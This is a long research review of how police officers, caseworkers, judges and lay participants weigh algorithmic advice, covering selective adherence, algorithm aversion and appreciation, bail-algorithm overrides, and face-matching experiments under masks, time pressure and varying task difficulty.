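Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a computer, whereas selective adherence means following advice when it fits what the person already believes. An officer who shows only selective adherence would accept advice that confirmed a suspicion and reject unwelcome advice, whether it came from a computer or a colleague. An officer who shows only aversion would give the computer less weight than the colleague, whether or not the advice was welcome. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it varies both the source of the advice and its fit with people's beliefs, as Alon-Barkat and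 Busuioc did. Selten and colleagues' experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot test for aversion, although average trust of around 5 out of 7 suggests that participants were not generally hostile to the system.

Aversion is also not simply the opposite of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a person who strongly over-relies on algorithms can't also be averse to them, but that someone who doesn't over-rely on them isn't necessarily averse and may simply use their advice well.

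These patterns can be hard to tell apart. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The researchers present this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. But a crew that already believed it was under attack might have rejected the same information from a human lookout, which would be selective adherence. Similarly, police officers who ignore crime forecasts may distrust software, or they may think they know their area better.

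### Evidence from officials at work

In survey experiments, officials judge invented cases, and their decisions have no consequences. Studies of officials at work avoid these problems, but researchers have less control over the advice officials receive.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), interviewed frontline officials whose organisations had introduced algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. But interviews are a weak test of deference, because few professionals will say that they let a computer decide for them, and people who have stopped checking may not have noticed.

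More recently, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether the authorities should intervene in a family. The caseworkers had a risk score for each case, but paid attention only to very high and very low scores. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to explain the difference away, saying that the algorithm overemphasised a family's history or particular risk factors and lacked knowledge of the context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

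The caseworkers are real officials making serious decisions, and their behaviour fits selective adherence better than automation bias. It doesn't look much like algorithm aversion either, because Eiermann and colleagues found that they objected to particular scores rather than to the tool on principle.

It is harder to judge whether those objections were good. An algorithm that relies on past records may well miss what a caseworker learned by telephone that morning, so the complaint about context could be sound. But anyone can make that complaint about any unwelcome score. One test would be to compare how closely caseworkers questioned scores they agreed with and scores they disagreed with. If they mentioned missing context only when they disagreed with a score, they were probably looking for an excuse to reject it.

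Selective adherence also implies that a score can make an official more confident in a decision they would have made anyway. This is hard to detect because the decision itself does not change. The effect might appear only later, for example if the official is slower to reconsider when new facts come in.

The Colorado study extends the Dutch police finding but doesn't replicate it, because it looks at families and risk scores rather than police officers and escape routes. A replication would need to give officers feedback over many recommendations, since neither the Dutch experiment nor the interviews show whether selective adherence persists after long use of a reliable system.

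### Which mistakes officers would catch

If officers do mainly follow advice they already agree with, they will catch some kinds of mistakes much more reliably than others. A recommendation to look for cash machine robbers on a quiet farm track would strike most officers as odd, and they would probably reject it. A high risk score for a young man whom they already distrust would seem right to them, so they could easily miss a mistake in it.

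Accepting mainly the advice they already agree with can change who suffers from the software's errors. Suppose that a risk tool wrongly rates 20 people as dangerous, and that officers already had unfounded suspicions about ten of them. The officers reject seven of the ten wrong ratings that surprise them, but only one of the ten that match their suspicions. Their review removes eight of the 20 errors, but nine of the 12 people still wrongly rated as dangerous are people they already suspected. That group's share of the errors has risen from half to three-quarters. If the suspicions follow ethnic lines, the final decisions will be less equal than the software's ratings were, even though there are fewer mistakes.

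The same habit limits what developers can achieve by removing a bias from the software, because officers who hold that bias will be inclined to reject recommendations that contradict it. Selten and colleagues therefore argue that police forces can't rely on individual officers to judge the quality of AI systems and need organisational safeguards.

It is unclear how often prejudice drives such decisions. The Dutch police experiment tested professional knowledge, and the stereotype effect in the teacher experiments was small and did not appear among civil servants. Some evidence comes from the courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.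 The review suggests that bias against an out-group may be responsible, though judges may also have been reacting to facts about the cases that the algorithm did not consider.

Police forces could miss this problem if they only count overrides. In the example, a force would see that officers had rejected eight of the 20 wrong ratings, and might reasonably conclude that its officers were thinking for themselves. It would have to compare the people whose ratings officers rejected with those whose ratings they accepted to find out whom the review had failed to protect.

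## The view that following the algorithm is often the better choice

Some researchers argue that officials would usually do better to follow a good algorithm, even when they disagree with it and can't see how it reached its answer. A driver who trusts the fuel gauge over her own guess is not biased, because the gauge is right more often than she is. Whether an officer should likewise defer to software depends first on which of them makes fewer mistakes.

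### Formulas compared with human judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple formulas predict people's behaviour better than experts do, and many experts rejected this. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies comparing mechanical prediction, where a formula or fixed rule combines the facts about a person, with clinical prediction, where someone weighs those facts in their head. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

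Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the human was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large advantage. The pattern held across tasks and regardless of how experienced the people were. People did worse relative to the formula when the information included an interview, which challenges the great faith some officers put in having met someone.

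An average over 136 studies does not show that a particular police tool works, or whether a person who sees the formula's answer can improve on it. The expectation that a person can do so is the usual reason for keeping an officer in charge.

### Whether people give algorithms too much weight

If algorithms are usually more accurate, it makes sense to give their advice extra weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that members of the public do this. In their judge-advisor experiments, the average weight on advice was:

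| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph (202 participants) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions (215) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another (286) | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Both labels were true because the algorithm averaged many people's guesses. Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

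In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. About 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. None of them had seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the result does not conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on an algorithm too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received a guess from one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway toward the single person's guess and adopted the algorithm's estimate outright. They actually moved 24% of the way toward the person's guess and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. They gave the algorithm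 more weight than the person, but fell further short of the ideal weight for it.

Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the United States government. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This is a reason to doubt that experienced officers will know when to follow an algorithm's advice, but the accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

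### Why overriding a more accurate system lowers accuracy

Suppose that a system answers 92.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an officer answers 75% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the officer is no more likely to be wrong on a question that the system gets wrong than on any other. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
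|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 692 | 231 |
| **System wrong** | 58 | 19 |

The officer and the system disagree on 289 questions, or about 29%. The officer is right on 58 of those, about one in five. An officer who overrides the system at every disagreement is right 75% of the time, while one who always defers is right 92.3% of the time.

The officer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what to do in a disagreement with the system. An officer who is right three-quarters of the time is right only a fifth of the time when this system contradicts them, and those cases may feel no different to the officer from any others.

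Officers can improve accuracy by choosing which disagreements to override. When the officer and the system give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so an override improves accuracy only if the officer is more likely to be right. If the system is equally reliable on both kinds of answer, the officer must be more than 92.3% sure from their own evidence, before considering the system's answer. A vague feeling that two faces look different would rarely be enough.

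An officer who always defers lets through all 77 of the system's mistakes. The force would get the same decisions from the software alone.

### Face matching with a more accurate system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, ran an experiment much like this example. They asked 160 members of the American public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with answers from a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers told them the system was right 95% of the time, and it gave each participant two wrong answers.

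Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, but participants would have scored 95% by copying the system. The gap was wider on a harder test taken by 101 people, who improved from 75.8% to 85.0% with a system that was right 97.6% of the time. Those data came from an earlier set of five experiments, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, in which Carragher and Hancock (2022) concluded that the human operator was limiting the team's performance.

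In the 2024 experiment, participants with the system's help still made about 3.5 mistakes in 40 pairs. Based on the group averages, they made about 2.6 of these by overturning a correct answer and 0.9 by accepting a wrong one, so rejecting good advice caused nearly three times as many mistakes as following bad advice.

The same data also support the view that people defer too readily. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people were right 78% of the time without its answer and 56% of the time when they saw it. Participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers and rejected about 7% of the right ones, so bad advice did less total damage only because it was rare.

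People had some sense of when to override the system. About 30% of their overrides were correct, compared with about 19% that would have been correct if they had stuck to the answers they gave unaided. But their overrides needed to be correct more than half the time to improve on the system.

The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained more from it than the 30 who did not (a median of 10 percentage points against 6.25). But they did worse on the pairs that the system got wrong, answering 53% correctly against 67%. Participants knew that the system was 95% accurate but predicted on average that they would score 81.5% with its help, so most seem to have expected to do worse than the system alone.

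Some people did combine the two well. Of the 160 participants, 37 matched the system's 95% accuracy and another 37 beat it, including 15 who made no mistakes. Those who matched or beat it had averaged 85.7% when working alone, compared with 79.2% for the others. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best operators are good at matching faces and also willing to trust the software. But the system made only two errors per person, so one lucky override could lift someone above 95%. The participants were also novices with unlimited time, and people match faces less accurately when rushed.

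Researchers have had more success combining an examiner's judgment with an algorithm's. In 2018, NIST, the American standards agency, described a test in which 87 trained facial examiners rated 20 very difficult pairs of face images on a seven-point scale. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than using either alone or combining two examiners' ratings. Unlike a simple "same" or "different", a rating shows how certain a judgment is, so an examiner's confident rating can outweigh an uncertain one from the algorithm.

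### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Participants in a face-matching experiment can judge only from the photographs, whereas real officials often have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated whether bail judges use such information well. They analysed 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020.

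A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. In this city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

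A lenient judge may override the algorithm without disagreeing with it about who is dangerous. To allow for this, the researchers compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have selected if it had released the same share. If the judge's group had more misconduct than the algorithm's group would have had, the judge was worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

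To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those defendants was close to what it would be if all were released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the rate if all were released, and repeated this for a range of scores.

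They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.

These figures depend on the extrapolation. Without the random assignment of cases, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But when Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favorable to the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

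The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after learning that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

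Judges' years of experience made no detectable difference. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, the only statistically significant link with a judge's background. The researchers tested several characteristics, so this link could be a coincidence. It also doesn't show how working officers would perform.

A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half. A court could therefore use past results to identify which judges' overrides are worth having, which would be more informative than asking judges how confident they are.

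### When an officer should override

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An officer who has spent half an hour with a suspect may have much better evidence. If a man stopped after a facial recognition alert shows a passport in another name and explains that the wanted man is his brother, the officer has information that the software lacked. The system's average accuracy is a poor guide to that case. Yet most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and it did not make them more accurate. The Colorado caseworkers who complained that a risk score missed the context may have been right about the score, but they may still have made a worse decision by ignoring it.

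The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. Carragher and colleagues note that people and facial recognition systems tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose that the officer in the worked example is right in only half of the 77 cases the system gets wrong, instead of three-quarters, but still scores 75% overall. The officer is then right in about 15% of disagreements, which makes overriding the system an even worse choice. Agreement is also less reassuring, because about 5% of the answers they share are wrong, compared with less than 3% if their errors are independent.

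Making mistakes on different questions from the system would help the officer, but not enough to justify overriding it every time. Even an officer who correctly answered all 77 questions the system got wrong would make 250 mistakes on other questions, and so would be right in only 24% of disagreements. The officer needs a way to recognise the system's mistakes. If most of them involve faces in deep shadow, for instance, the officer can rely on their own judgment for those faces and defer to the system on the rest.

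Accuracy also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. Suppose the software reports a match, the officer disagrees, and the software has an 80% chance of being right. Arresting the person makes sense only if a wrongful arrest is less than four times as bad as letting a wanted person go. The officer could reasonably decide not to arrest the person but still ask a few questions. Spanish police use a score to assess the risk of further domestic violence. Missing a real danger there may lead to a death, which can justify protecting someone whom the score rates as low risk.

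The bail judges' results do not seem to reflect a choice to accept more missed court dates in order to prevent more violent crime. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Finally, a system may be less accurate in police work than in the laboratory. The best facial recognition systems score above 99.9% on standard sets of high-quality photographs, but that does not guarantee they will do as well on a blurred frame from a shop camera. If a system's accuracy fell to 70% on such images while an officer's stayed at 75%, the officer would be right in 56% of disagreements and should trust their own judgment. But people also do worse on poor images, so poor image quality does not by itself make the officer the better judge. A force would have to test both on the kind of images it uses.

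Even with good photographs, people often make mistakes when they review face recognition results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained people made mistakes on more than half of the candidate lists they reviewed, which were drawn from real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. The researchers concluded that, under those conditions, the software and its human reviewer together would be about half as accurate as the software was in benchmark tests.

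## Whether harder tasks make people rely on algorithms more than on other people

Reviewing a candidate list is hard even for passport officers who do it every day. People generally take more advice when a task is hard, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Some researchers go further and claim that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than reliance on people. If so, an officer comparing two blurred faces might accept a judgment from software that they would dispute from a colleague.

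Testing this claim requires varying both task difficulty and the stated source of the advice, and few experiments do both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that studies often leave out task difficulty.

### Counting people in photographs

Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson varied task difficulty and whether advice came from an algorithm or other people in three online experiments with a total of 1,500 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Bogert's *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (2021) reports the full results and two further experiments on other kinds of task.

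Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. Each participant saw five easy and five hard photographs, with crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was one corner of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. Participants earned $1.50, and the most accurate fifth received a bonus of 50 cents. In the first experiment, people were slower, less accurate and less confident on the hard photographs, as the researchers intended.

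Participants saw the same numerical advice, labelled either as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. A crowd is a demanding comparison for the algorithm because people give more weight to the average of many guesses than to one person's.

The main results were:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 530 | 514 | 456 |
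| Labels each person saw | One | Both | One |
| Advice | Always right | Always right | Half right, half double the true number |
| Extra weight on advice labelled as an algorithm's | 0.108 | 0.027 (not significant) | 0.059 |
| Further extra weight on hard photographs | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

The last row shows that the algorithm's advantage over the crowd was slightly larger on hard photographs in all three experiments. Each result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.029, 0.037 and 0.028), but three separate groups of people are unlikely to produce such similar figures by chance.

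In experiment 2, people probably favoured the algorithm over other people on easy photographs too, though by less than on hard ones. Bogert and colleagues concluded from the estimate of 0.027 that people gave the two sources equal weight on easy photographs, and that algorithm appreciation came entirely from the hard ones. But their statistical model let the effect of the label vary with the accuracy of a person's first guess, and 0.027 is the estimate for someone whose guess ranked last. For a participant of average accuracy, the estimate is about 0.05.

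The models also give the approximate weight that a participant of average accuracy put on each kind of advice:

| | Crowd's advice | Algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, easy** | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| **Experiment 1, hard** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Experiment 2, easy** | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| **Experiment 2, hard** | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The advice in these two experiments was always right, so they measure how much participants relied on advice, not whether they would follow wrong advice. Participants would have done best to adopt the advice whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Even on hard photographs with an algorithm's advice, they moved their answers less than two-thirds of the way toward it. Relying more on the algorithm when the task got harder made their answers more accurate.

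The design may also have made the label more influential than it would be at work. The researchers printed the source of the advice in bold and told participants to note it, whereas an officer glancing at an alert may think much less about where it came from. Several participants in experiment 2 misunderstood the instruction and copied the advice. The researchers excluded everyone who always copied or always ignored the advice, including 67 people in that experiment.

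### How much of the shift had to do with the algorithm

In experiment 1, participants gave the crowd's advice 0.132 more weight when the photograph was hard than when it was easy. For the algorithm's advice, the increase was 0.169, or about 0.037 larger. About 78% of the shift toward the algorithm would therefore have happened with human advice too.

Suppose a photograph shows 2,000 people and a participant first guesses 1,000. A hard photograph raises the second guess by about 132 people, whichever label the advice has. The algorithm label raises it by about 95 on any photograph. Combining a hard photograph with the algorithm label adds another 37, a real effect but the smallest of the three.

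The share depends somewhat on whether the model adjusts for how confident people were in their first guess. The 0.132 comes from a model without this adjustment. In the fuller model, which includes it and produced the 0.108 and 0.036 in the first table, difficulty adds only 0.081 to the weight on the crowd's advice, and the share falls to 69%. People take more advice on hard tasks partly because they are less sure of themselves, so adjusting for confidence removes some of the effect of difficulty. Experiment 2 gives similar shares, 75% without the adjustment and 70% with it.

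In these experiments, people relied more on algorithms as tasks got harder, but they also relied much more on crowds.

### When the advice was wrong

In experiment 3, half of the advice was 100% too high, so a photograph of 1,000 people came with advice of 2,000. The approximate weights for a participant of average accuracy, calculated from the model's estimates and the overall average, were:

| | Crowd's advice | Algorithm's advice |
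|---|---|---|
| **Easy photograph, right advice** | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| **Easy photograph, wrong advice** | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| **Hard photograph, right advice** | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| **Hard photograph, wrong advice** | 0.45 | 0.58 |

On easy photographs, people could often tell that the advice was wrong and gave it less weight. The reduction was larger for the algorithm (0.149) than for the crowd (0.114). Bogert and colleagues describe this as a larger penalty for algorithms that give bad advice.

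Even with the penalty, people gave wrong advice from the algorithm more weight than the same wrong advice from the crowd, because they gave the algorithm's advice more weight to begin with. The penalty is not evidence of algorithm aversion, because the model compares the weight people gave to right and wrong advice and does not measure whether one bad answer made them distrust the next.

On hard photographs, people gave wrong advice about as much weight as right advice. At these weights, someone whose first guess was a correct 1,000 and who was then advised 2,000 would move to about 1,450 if the advice came from the crowd and 1,580 if it came from the algorithm. Difficulty therefore made people want advice and left them unable to judge whether it was any good. They were at least as bad at judging the crowd's advice as the algorithm's.

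Experiment 3 also qualifies the estimate of four-fifths. Averaged over right and wrong advice, about 74% of the shift would have happened with the crowd's advice too. For right advice alone, the share was only about 36% after adjusting for confidence. People already gave extra weight to right advice on the easy photographs, where they could recognise it, so there was less room for difficulty to increase that weight.

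### Why an algorithm might gain more on hard tasks

As a task gets harder, people may increasingly expect an algorithm to do it better than other people would. Someone who finds it nearly impossible to count the crowd in a packed stadium can reasonably assume that 5,000 strangers found it difficult too, while software might count every head. They would then give the algorithm more weight because they think it is more accurate, not because they are especially willing to obey machines.

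*Interacting with Man or Machine* supports this explanation only indirectly, because it measured how well people reasoned rather than whether they took advice. People worked on puzzles that required them to think through another player's reasoning. They reasoned better with human partners on simple puzzles and better with an AI on difficult ones. In further experiments with human experts as partners, the researchers found that the difference came from knowing that the AI reasoned correctly, not from its being a machine.

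People may also think an algorithm is more confident in its answer than a person would be. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch a person or an AI make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The person and the AI behaved identically, but participants thought the AI was more confident. The gap depended on what participants believed about the AI's abilities, and was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions. An officer might likewise assume the software is certain about a dark image, even if its similarity score barely passed the threshold.

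Saving effort is a less convincing explanation for the extra effect. Bogert and colleagues expected people to spend less time on their second estimate when an algorithm advised them, especially on hard photographs, but found no such difference in any experiment. The test was weak, because participants earned a fixed sum for the task and so all had a reason to hurry. In all three experiments, participants' confidence on hard photographs rose more after the algorithm's advice than after the crowd's.

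### Studies that found no difference or the opposite

Earlier results were mixed. Bogert and colleagues report that Logg and colleagues found that difficulty did not affect algorithm appreciation. Bogert and colleagues argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and more precisely. This is plausible, since a corner of a crowd is easier to count than the whole crowd.

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a 2020 study of a forecasting tournament, Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that forecasters mostly used their own information and took the machine's advice when the task was difficult. That conclusion agrees with Bogert's about the direction of the effect, but Bogert cites the study as finding that people rely less on algorithms when tasks are harder. Abeliuk and colleagues also found that only the best forecasters recognised the questions on which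 the machine was more helpful.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) poses the more serious challenge. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding those who failed a check with celebrity faces. Volunteers looked at 12 pairs of photographs and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a human or a computer had chosen it. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

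The labels influenced people's answers. When a pair showed two different people, volunteers wrongly called it a match 19% of the time with no label, 25% with the label "same person" and 17% with the label "different people".

Labels changed the rate of false matches by almost the same amount whether they came from a computer (8.7 percentage points) or a human (8.3). Yet 18% of volunteers had said they did not trust other people to identify someone, and only 8% had said this of computers.

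Howard and colleagues also found that the labels shifted how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match. After reading "same person", volunteers accepted a weaker likeness. Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not measurably change, though it would have worsened if the labels had distracted them from the faces.

The task was hard, because the researchers had chosen pairs that were difficult for a commercial algorithm, and volunteers without labels got only about 75% right. If difficulty makes people rely more on algorithms than on other people, the computer's label should have had more influence than the human's. The human source was also a single unnamed reviewer, who should have been less persuasive than a crowd of 5,000.

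But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two sources. Based on a rough calculation from its published statistics, the estimated difference is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which is as large as the effect of the labels. All the pairs were difficult, so the experiment also could not test whether the difference grows with difficulty.

The tasks also differed. Bogert's participants committed to a number before they saw the advice, while Howard's volunteers saw the label and the faces together. Seeing a label alongside the faces may influence someone's first impression, whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. But Kahn and colleagues recorded a first answer in their aircraft experiment, and they too found no significant difference between advice from an AI and advice from a human analyst. The evidence that people rely on algorithms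 more than on other people is weak when the comparison is with one person rather than a crowd.

### Faces behind surgical masks

Two later studies tested whether people rely more on an algorithm when face matching is harder. Neither included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than reliance on other people.

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) used almost the same task as the 2020 experiment, but digitally added a surgical mask to one face in each pair for some of the 150 participants. When the labels supposedly came from an algorithm, accuracy was about 80% without masks and between 63% and 70% with them.

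The masks also made the labels more influential. Among pairs that showed different people, the share that participants wrongly called a match was:

| | Label read "different people" | Label read "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| **No mask** | 16% | 21% |
| **Mask** | 13% | 33% |

A wrong "same person" label raised false matches by 5 percentage points without masks and by 20 with them, a statistically significant difference. The labels also shifted how much likeness people required for a match, and that shift grew from 0.21 without masks to 0.45 with them on a standard statistical scale.

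Participants were equally sure of their answers with and without masks on the faces, averaging 1.88 on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"). With masked faces, they relied more on the algorithm and made more mistakes, apparently without noticing either.

In a second study of 497 people, some participants read that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others read 95%. Its labels were actually right half the time. The shift for masked faces was 0.16 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, compared with 0.45 in the first study. Barragan and colleagues conclude that reminding people that algorithms make mistakes reduces the algorithms' influence. That conclusion is fairly secure for the group told 65%, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.45 could be chance. The comparison is also between two separate studies, because everyone in the second study who saw masked faces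 with labels was given an accuracy figure.

### Face matching under time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the American public 78 pairs of faces. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then decided whether it showed one person or two, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final decision. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The "before" figures in this table are calculated from the published averages:

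| Viewing time | Right before the system's answer | Right after it | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 seconds** | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| **5 seconds** | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| **10 seconds** | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped people most when they had the least time, with a gain of 14.8 percentage points at 2 seconds and 12.2 at 10 seconds. People also changed their decisions more often when they had less time, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the system.

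But people with less time made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right and had more chances to switch to its answer. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that participants switched in about half of their disagreements with the system, whether they had 2 seconds or 10. Time pressure may have had little effect on their willingness to defer when the system contradicted them.

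The significant result came from Hua and colleagues' second experiment. In their first, a preregistered experiment with an easier set of faces, the pattern was in the direction they predicted but was not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They think participants did so well unaided that the system had little room to help, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the first result.

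Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would follow more of the system's wrong answers under time pressure, but they found no significant increase. Wrong advice clearly reduced the share of correct answers at every time limit, by 44% with 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The reductions were larger at the two shorter limits, as predicted, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, too few to establish whether time pressure has an effect.

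Participants' confidence in their first answer predicted switching much better than time pressure did. When the system was right, people switched to its answer in 30% of the trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% of the trials where they had called it definite. When the system was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. Unsure people were thus about as likely to adopt a wrong answer as a right one, much like Bogert's participants on the hard photographs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a similar pattern. People who chose to see an AI's advice were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically, whether or not it was correct. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty.

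In the time pressure experiment, the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants who were surprised by the answer could not check the faces again. This may have increased reliance in every condition. Officers comparing two pictures on a screen can usually look at them again after seeing the system's answer.

### Tasks without a correct answer

Counting a crowd and deciding whether two photographs show the same person are tasks with correct answers, but many official decisions don't have one. There may be no correct amount of bail, for instance, only amounts that strike a better or worse balance between a defendant's liberty and the risk to others.

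Bogert's two further experiments looked at tasks of this kind. In the first, 419 people wrote captions for pictures, saw a suggested caption labelled as coming from "an algorithm" or "a crowd", and could then keep, change or replace their own. The easy task was to describe a landscape and the hard one to write a joke for a magazine cartoon. The label had no significant effect on whether people took the suggestion, and task difficulty did not change this.

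That result may no longer hold. In 2021, people had good reason to doubt that an algorithm could write a joke, and Bogert's introduction describes writing a coherent novel as far beyond what algorithms could do. Participants who now use language models every day might respond differently to the same label.

The second experiment is closer to criminal justice. Bogert wrote short cases based on real bail hearings and asked 353 members of the public to set bail. Participants then saw a figure from an algorithm trained on 5,000 similar cases, or the average from 5,000 people who had reviewed the case. Labeling the advice as an algorithm's increased the weight participants gave it by 0.029, which was not statistically significant, and task difficulty changed this effect by −0.002.

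Bogert concludes that the type of task matters, but the bail experiment is weak evidence about difficulty because it had only a quarter as many observations as the first counting experiment. Its margin of error for the combined effect of difficulty and label runs from about −0.08 to 0.07, which easily includes the 0.036 to 0.038 found for crowds.

Bogert also had trouble making cases harder. Pilot tests tried seven methods, and three judges said they found all bail decisions about equally difficult. In the final version, participants read a made-up statement that a judge had found the case easy or hard. They spent about 31% longer on the "hard" cases but gave advice no more weight. Without any increase in reliance on advice, the experiment could hardly show whether difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than on people.

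The claim that the label itself matters less in such tasks has better support. When Bogert combined data from the counting, caption and bail experiments, the algorithm's advantage was 0.106 larger for counting than for captions, or 0.077 when each task contributed the same number of observations. Bogert did not use the combined data to test whether the extra effect of difficulty also varied between tasks.

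Newer studies also find that reliance depends on the kind of decision. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on AI advice when they estimated incomes than when they predicted whether offenders would reoffend or how people would judge a date. One participant wrote of the reoffending task, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". The researchers point to the high stakes. The lack of a correct answer cannot fully explain the result, because whether someone reoffends is a matter of fact. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a study of personnel selection, participants showed little sign of algorithm appreciation or aversion. The researchers suggest this may be because choosing an employee is partly subjective.

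### What officers might do in hard cases

None of these experiments tested police officers, but some of the findings should apply to facial recognition better than others. Comparing faces has a correct answer, and participants in the face-matching studies did much the same task as an officer reviewing an alert. Those studies give good reason to expect officers to rely more on the software when a face is partly covered, and some reason to expect it when time is short. Training might weaken the effect, since most of the participants described here were novices, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people who lack expertise rely more heavily on AI as tasks become more complex.

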